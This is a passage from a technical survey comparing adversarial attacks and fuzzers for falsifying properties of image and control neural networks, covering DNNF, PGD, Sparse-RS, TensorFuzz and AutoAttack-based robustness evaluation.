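An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values. If a linear classifier had that many inputs and any 50 of the best 50,000 were enough for an attack, the search would need fewer than 900 queries on average. Measuring each input's effect separately would take about 150,000 queries.

### Rewriting other properties as attack targets

Standard attacks search for an input that changes the network's label, but a tester may want to check other properties. In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer show how to rewrite many of these properties so that an ordinary attack can search for a violation. One of their examples is DroNet, a network that flies a drone by predicting a steering angle $A$ and a collision probability $P$ from a camera image. The property requires $A$ to be between −5 and 5 degrees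 whenever $P$ is at most 0.1.

Their tool, DNNF, first works out what would count as a violation. Here it would be $P\le0.1$ together with either $A>5$ or $A<-5$, so the tool creates two separate search problems. For each, it adds layers at both ends of the network. The layer at the front stretches inputs between 0 and 1 to whatever range the property allows. The layers at the back measure how far each condition for a violation is from being met and add up the shortfalls. For a turn of more than 5 degrees, the total is

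$$S=\max(0,\;P-0.1)+\max(0,\;5-A).$$

(The tool treats "more than 5" as "at least the next number the computer can represent".)

The extended network outputs "no violation" when $S$ is above zero, so an attack only has to change that output. An image with $P=0.3$ and $A=2$ gives $S=0.2+3=3.2$. If the attack finds an image with $P=0.05$ and $A=6$, then $S=0$ and the image violates the property. The batch fuzzer by Zhang and Sui also adds layers for the input limits and the output check.

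PGD can follow the gradient of the total $S$, but $S$ adds a probability to a number of degrees. In the example, the angle accounts for 3 of the 3.2, so an attack may mainly change the angle rather than the probability. Rescaling the two conditions might help.

The method covers properties that consist of linear inequalities. This covered 16 of the 17 sets of test problems that Shriver and colleagues examined, though most of those sets contained mainly ordinary robustness properties. The method can also compare two networks by joining them into one.

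DNNF later entered *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) with PGD as its search method. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses DNNF to look for violations in a network built from a physical system's data. Any counterexample found in that network still has to be tested on the physical system itself.

### Attacks and TensorFuzz on the same problems

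Shriver and colleagues ran five attacks, including FGSM, BIM and PGD, alongside TensorFuzz. Each method had up to an hour per problem. PGD restarted until it succeeded or ran out of time, while the other attacks ran once.

TensorFuzz did better than every attack on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. But on DAVE, a steering network that takes images with 30,000 values, TensorFuzz found no violations in 100 problems, while BIM found violations in 74, PGD in 73 and FGSM in 69. All the methods together found violations in 82. The four verifiers in the study found 33 between them, all of which the attacks also found.

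Shriver and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs made the difference, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with weights of equal size. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the best direction, the output changes in proportion to $n$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically changes in proportion to $\sqrt n$. Following the gradient is therefore about $\sqrt n$ times as effective as random changes, which is 2.2 times for 5 inputs and 173 times for 30,000.

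The DAVE problems also allowed only small changes to a given image. On 20 MNIST problems that allowed any image, TensorFuzz, BIM and PGD all found every violation. So the tight limit on changes, as well as the number of inputs, may have hurt TensorFuzz on DAVE. The number of inputs probably matters by itself, because only BIM and PGD found violations in all ten DroNet problems, which have 40,000 inputs and no such limit.

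A search without gradients can do well on small networks if the property being tested guides it. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a search that samples inputs for ACAS Xu and moves towards those closest to a violation. For the same property, it needed 36 samples on one network and 69,740 on another, where it succeeded in 96 of 100 runs. A search budget that is ample for one network can therefore be much too small for another with the same design.

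Attacks can miss violations too. DeepFool, another gradient attack, found 44 violations on a smaller version of DAVE and none on the full-sized one, perhaps because Shriver and colleagues kept its default settings. They recommend running several methods at once and stopping when any of them finds a violation.

### Access, queries and distance

These are the main differences when the task is to find a failure near one image:

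| | PGD | Sparse-RS | The game | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Gradients | Class scores | Class label | Outputs and some activations |
| Network runs per image | Up to 40–2,000 on digits, each with a gradient | Median 25 on VGG with 150 pixels | Not reported | Set by the tester |
| Distance of the failure | Anywhere within the limit | Up to $k$ pixels | As small as the search can make it | Anywhere within the limit, if there is one |
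| Evidence on missed failures | At least two fifths in the weakest digit run | At most 1.8% of images on VGG with 50 pixels | None of 500 in the targeted traffic-light test | All 82 known violations on DAVE |

The four methods can't be ranked from these figures, which come from different networks, images and limits. The DAVE problems allow a direct comparison of attacks with a fuzzer, but none of these studies compares the game with PGD or Sparse-RS. The game's developers compared it with Carlini-Wagner and JSMA, and DeepGame's tests also left out PGD. Croce and colleagues tested a version of JSMA, but on other networks and with a different loss, so JSMA can't serve as a common baseline for the two sets of results.

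The game probably needs more queries than Sparse-RS. The network classifies the image after every move, so a simulated game of 50 moves takes 50 queries. That is twice Sparse-RS's median for a complete attack with 150 pixels, and the tree search plays many such games. However, the game rewards finding misclassified images closer to the original, and it needs only the predicted label. Sparse-RS needs the network's scores to compute the margin it reduces.

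PGD and Sparse-RS stop at any failure within a set limit on the change to the input. A tester who wants the failure nearest the original input can repeat the attack with smaller limits. If PGD succeeds at 0.3 and fails at 0.15, the next limit to try would be 0.225, halfway between them. Minimum-norm attacks such as Carlini-Wagner search directly for the smallest change that causes a failure, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) is about combining such attacks.

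### When gradients don't help

The case for fuzzing is strongest for finding invalid numbers, because a gradient doesn't help find NaN unless the tester already suspects a particular calculation. A tester who suspects one could use DNNF and PGD to check that no raw score exceeds 88, since that condition is a linear inequality.

Disagreement between model versions is a weaker case for fuzzing. Rounding changes values in jumps, so the difference between a network and its 16-bit copy gives a poor gradient. But an attack can look for disagreements by pushing the original network towards a tie between two classes, where they tend to occur. Gradients also work when both networks are smooth. Shriver and colleagues compared two different CIFAR10 classifiers on 291 properties, and PGD found the most violations, though TensorFuzz found at least one that no other method did.

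Some input changes have no gradient because they come in whole steps, such as replacing a character or choosing between fog and rain. A fuzzer and a random search guided by the margin can both handle these changes easily. Croce and colleagues also used Sparse-RS on malware detection, where every input feature is 0 or 1. A fuzzer's advantage here is that it can keep many varied inputs instead of improving just one.

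Gradients can also take too much computation or be misleading. The digit classifiers ABS and Binary ABS run a long optimisation for every prediction, which makes gradients impractical to calculate. When their developers tested them with a black-box attack that could change 12 pixels, the two models misclassified 31% and 23% of images. Croce and colleagues raised these error rates to 55% and 51% on 100 images with Sparse-RS, a better search that doesn't use coverage. The classifiers were therefore much less robust than they had seemed.

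### Gradient steps inside fuzzers

A fuzzer that ignores an available gradient is hard to justify, and several tools do use gradients. DeepXplore followed them in 2017, and half of the mutations in Zhang and Sui's 2026 fuzzer are PGD or FGSM steps. For a mutation of size $\eta$, their version of PGD starts at a random point within $\eta$ of the current image and takes $T$ steps of size $2\eta/T$.

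Zhang and Sui compared this fuzzer only with their own slower baseline, not with plain PGD. Their timings suggest that PGD might find the first failures just as quickly. The fuzzer found its first violation after 0.06 seconds on traffic signs, 0.60 seconds on CIFAR100 and 1.09 seconds on TinyImageNet. At its average speed, it would have run at most about three batches in each case, so coverage had hardly any time to guide the search. A fair test would run PGD with restarts on the same problems for the same time and count how many properties each method breaks.

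### How researchers measure robustness now

In 2025 and 2026, the standard measure for image classifiers is accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One accepts any wrong class and the other aims for particular ones.
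- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for a small change that reaches a particular wrong class.
- Square Attack is a black-box random search that changes square blocks of pixels and keeps changes that help, much like Sparse-RS.

None of the four attacks uses a two-player game, tree search or a coverage criterion. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

AutoAttack became popular because many defences had looked more robust than they were. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), these defences hid or distorted the gradient, so simple gradient attacks failed on networks that stronger attacks could still fool. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and so helps to expose such defences. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a developer can't make a network look robust by choosing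 a weak attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust networks from this leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as its standard tool.

The test takes a lot of computation, so some researchers run a smaller version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images, reduces the attacks from 100 steps to 40 and drops FAB as too weak to matter. The resulting accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard.

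An AutoAttack score also applies only to the chosen distance. The usual limit for CIFAR10 is an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255, or about 0.03. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one training method gives 44% accuracy at this limit and 7% at 32/255. A network's score at 8/255 does not directly measure the failures that the game-based search targets, in which a few pixels change completely. Networks look much less robust when tested against several kinds of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, and reports that the models' worst-case performance was below random guessing.
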